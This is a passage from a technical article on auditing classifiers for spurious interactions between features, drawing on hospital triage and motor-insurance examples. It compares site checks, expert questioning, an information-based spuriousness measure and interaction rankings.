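Other things may have changed in the meantime, such as the patients, the scanners or the standard for calling a case urgent, so the auditor should calculate the gap between predicted and observed urgency in each of the four groups. If the gap is similar in all four, the cause is probably general. If it appears only when both attributes are present, the pair is the likely cause.

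The choice of site or period matters more than the number of records. If other hospitals also reserve portable machines for their sickest patients, a classifier that treats all portable scans as urgent will do well there too. The auditor should look for a site or period where the suspected reason for the pattern doesn't apply, which requires at least a guess about the reason.

An insurer could do the same for B12. It knows which brand the code stands for, so it could look at new cars of that brand in another country's portfolio, or compare rental cars with private ones. Outside researchers can't match the code to other data, but they could check whether the high rate persists across policies of different lengths. That would help test whether wrong periods of cover explain the high rate.

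### Asking people who know the field

A single conversation, for example with a radiographer, can sometimes settle whether a pair is spurious. But experts can come up with a plausible explanation for almost any pattern.

*Boosting insights in insurance tariff plans with tree-based machine learning methods* (2019) offers several such explanations for a different set of motor policies. Young policyholders had more claims if their car was between 5 and 15 years old, which "could indicate" new drivers who buy their first car second-hand. Claims fell sharply for cars around 19 years old, perhaps because these are vintage cars that people seldom drive. Both explanations are sensible and suitably cautious, but each came after the pattern was found. If claims had risen for 19-year-old cars, worn brakes would have explained it equally well.

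A better approach is for the auditor to question the expert before showing the result. The auditor could mix flagged pairs with ordinary ones and ask which should interact, in which direction and why. Each reason should lead to a testable prediction. For example, if the vintage-car explanation is right, the fall in claims should disappear once the model accounts for distance driven.

Experts can also miss spurious pairs. Richman, Scognamiglio and Wüthrich (2025) warn in *Tree-like Pairwise Interaction Networks* that relying on expert judgement to choose interactions can introduce subjectivity and bias. Their subject is how actuaries build models, but the warning applies equally to audits. An expert who shares the hospital's habits may regard the portable-scan pattern as normal medical practice.

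### Measuring spuriousness in the data

Halder and colleagues propose a measure that uses the dataset instead of the model. The analyst first divides the features into core features, which ought to determine the label, and spurious ones. The information that the two groups jointly give about the label then splits into four parts:

total = unique to the spurious features + unique to the core features + redundant + synergistic.

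Redundant information about the label is available from either the core or the spurious features, and synergistic information only from both together. The measure of spuriousness is the information about the label that only the spurious features provide. It is zero exactly when some random transformation of the core features could imitate the spurious ones for the purpose of predicting the label.

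In the bird photographs, the information unique to the background was much larger than any information in the birds. This unique information dropped sharply after Halder and colleagues reweighted the data to balance the groups. When they mixed the backgrounds to different degrees, worst-group accuracy improved as the unique information fell. A developer can therefore use the measure before training to check whether a model is likely to rely on the background.

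The measure is less suitable for finding a pair. In the triage data with independent attributes, A and B together provide 0.18 bits of information about urgency. If the analyst treats both as spurious and the core features provide nothing, the measure is 0.18. But the analyst might treat only A, the portable machine, as spurious and B, the hospital, as core, because hospitals do treat different kinds of patients. A and B each have the same relationship to urgency when taken singly, so B can substitute perfectly for A and the measure is zero. About 0.05 of the 0.18 bits are redundant, and the other 0.13, which make up most of the shortcut, are synergistic information that the measure leaves out.

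An analyst could calculate the synergistic part for every pair instead, but the result would not separate the portable scans from a genuine pair such as smoking and asbestos. The calculation also needs labelled data and describes those data rather than the model. An auditor who uses recent hospital records may get a low value because the pattern has disappeared from those records, even though the classifier still relies on it. For images, Halder and colleagues first have to assign each picture to one of a limited number of clusters, so the result can also depend on the clustering.

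### When a ranking is worth computing

If the auditor already suspects A and B, an interaction index adds little. Querying the model on all four combinations of A and B for 2,000 records takes 8,000 predictions, and the four averages are easier to understand than a single score. The auditor can see from them whether the model behaves like 4AB or like 2A + 2B, and doesn't have to choose between indices.

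A ranking is more useful when the auditor does not already suspect a particular pair. Thirty attributes form 435 pairs, with 1,740 groups in total. If an auditor compared the error rate in every group with the average and tested each at the 5% level, about 87 would look unusual by chance. Many of the groups would also be too small to test. Ranking the pairs by interaction energy needs no labels and leaves a list small enough for people to examine with the checks above.

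The French data fall between these cases. An actuary could look through tables for all 36 pairs in an afternoon, though the one for vehicle age and brand has up to 132 cells. The ranking put that table first, and the energy within it was concentrated in a single cell. The raw claim rates then indicated that something about new B12 cars needed an explanation.

An additive shortcut such as 2A + 2B produces no interaction, so an auditor should check any pair that someone has good reason to suspect, even if it ranks low. A radiographer's report that portable scans from one hospital are unusual would be such a reason.
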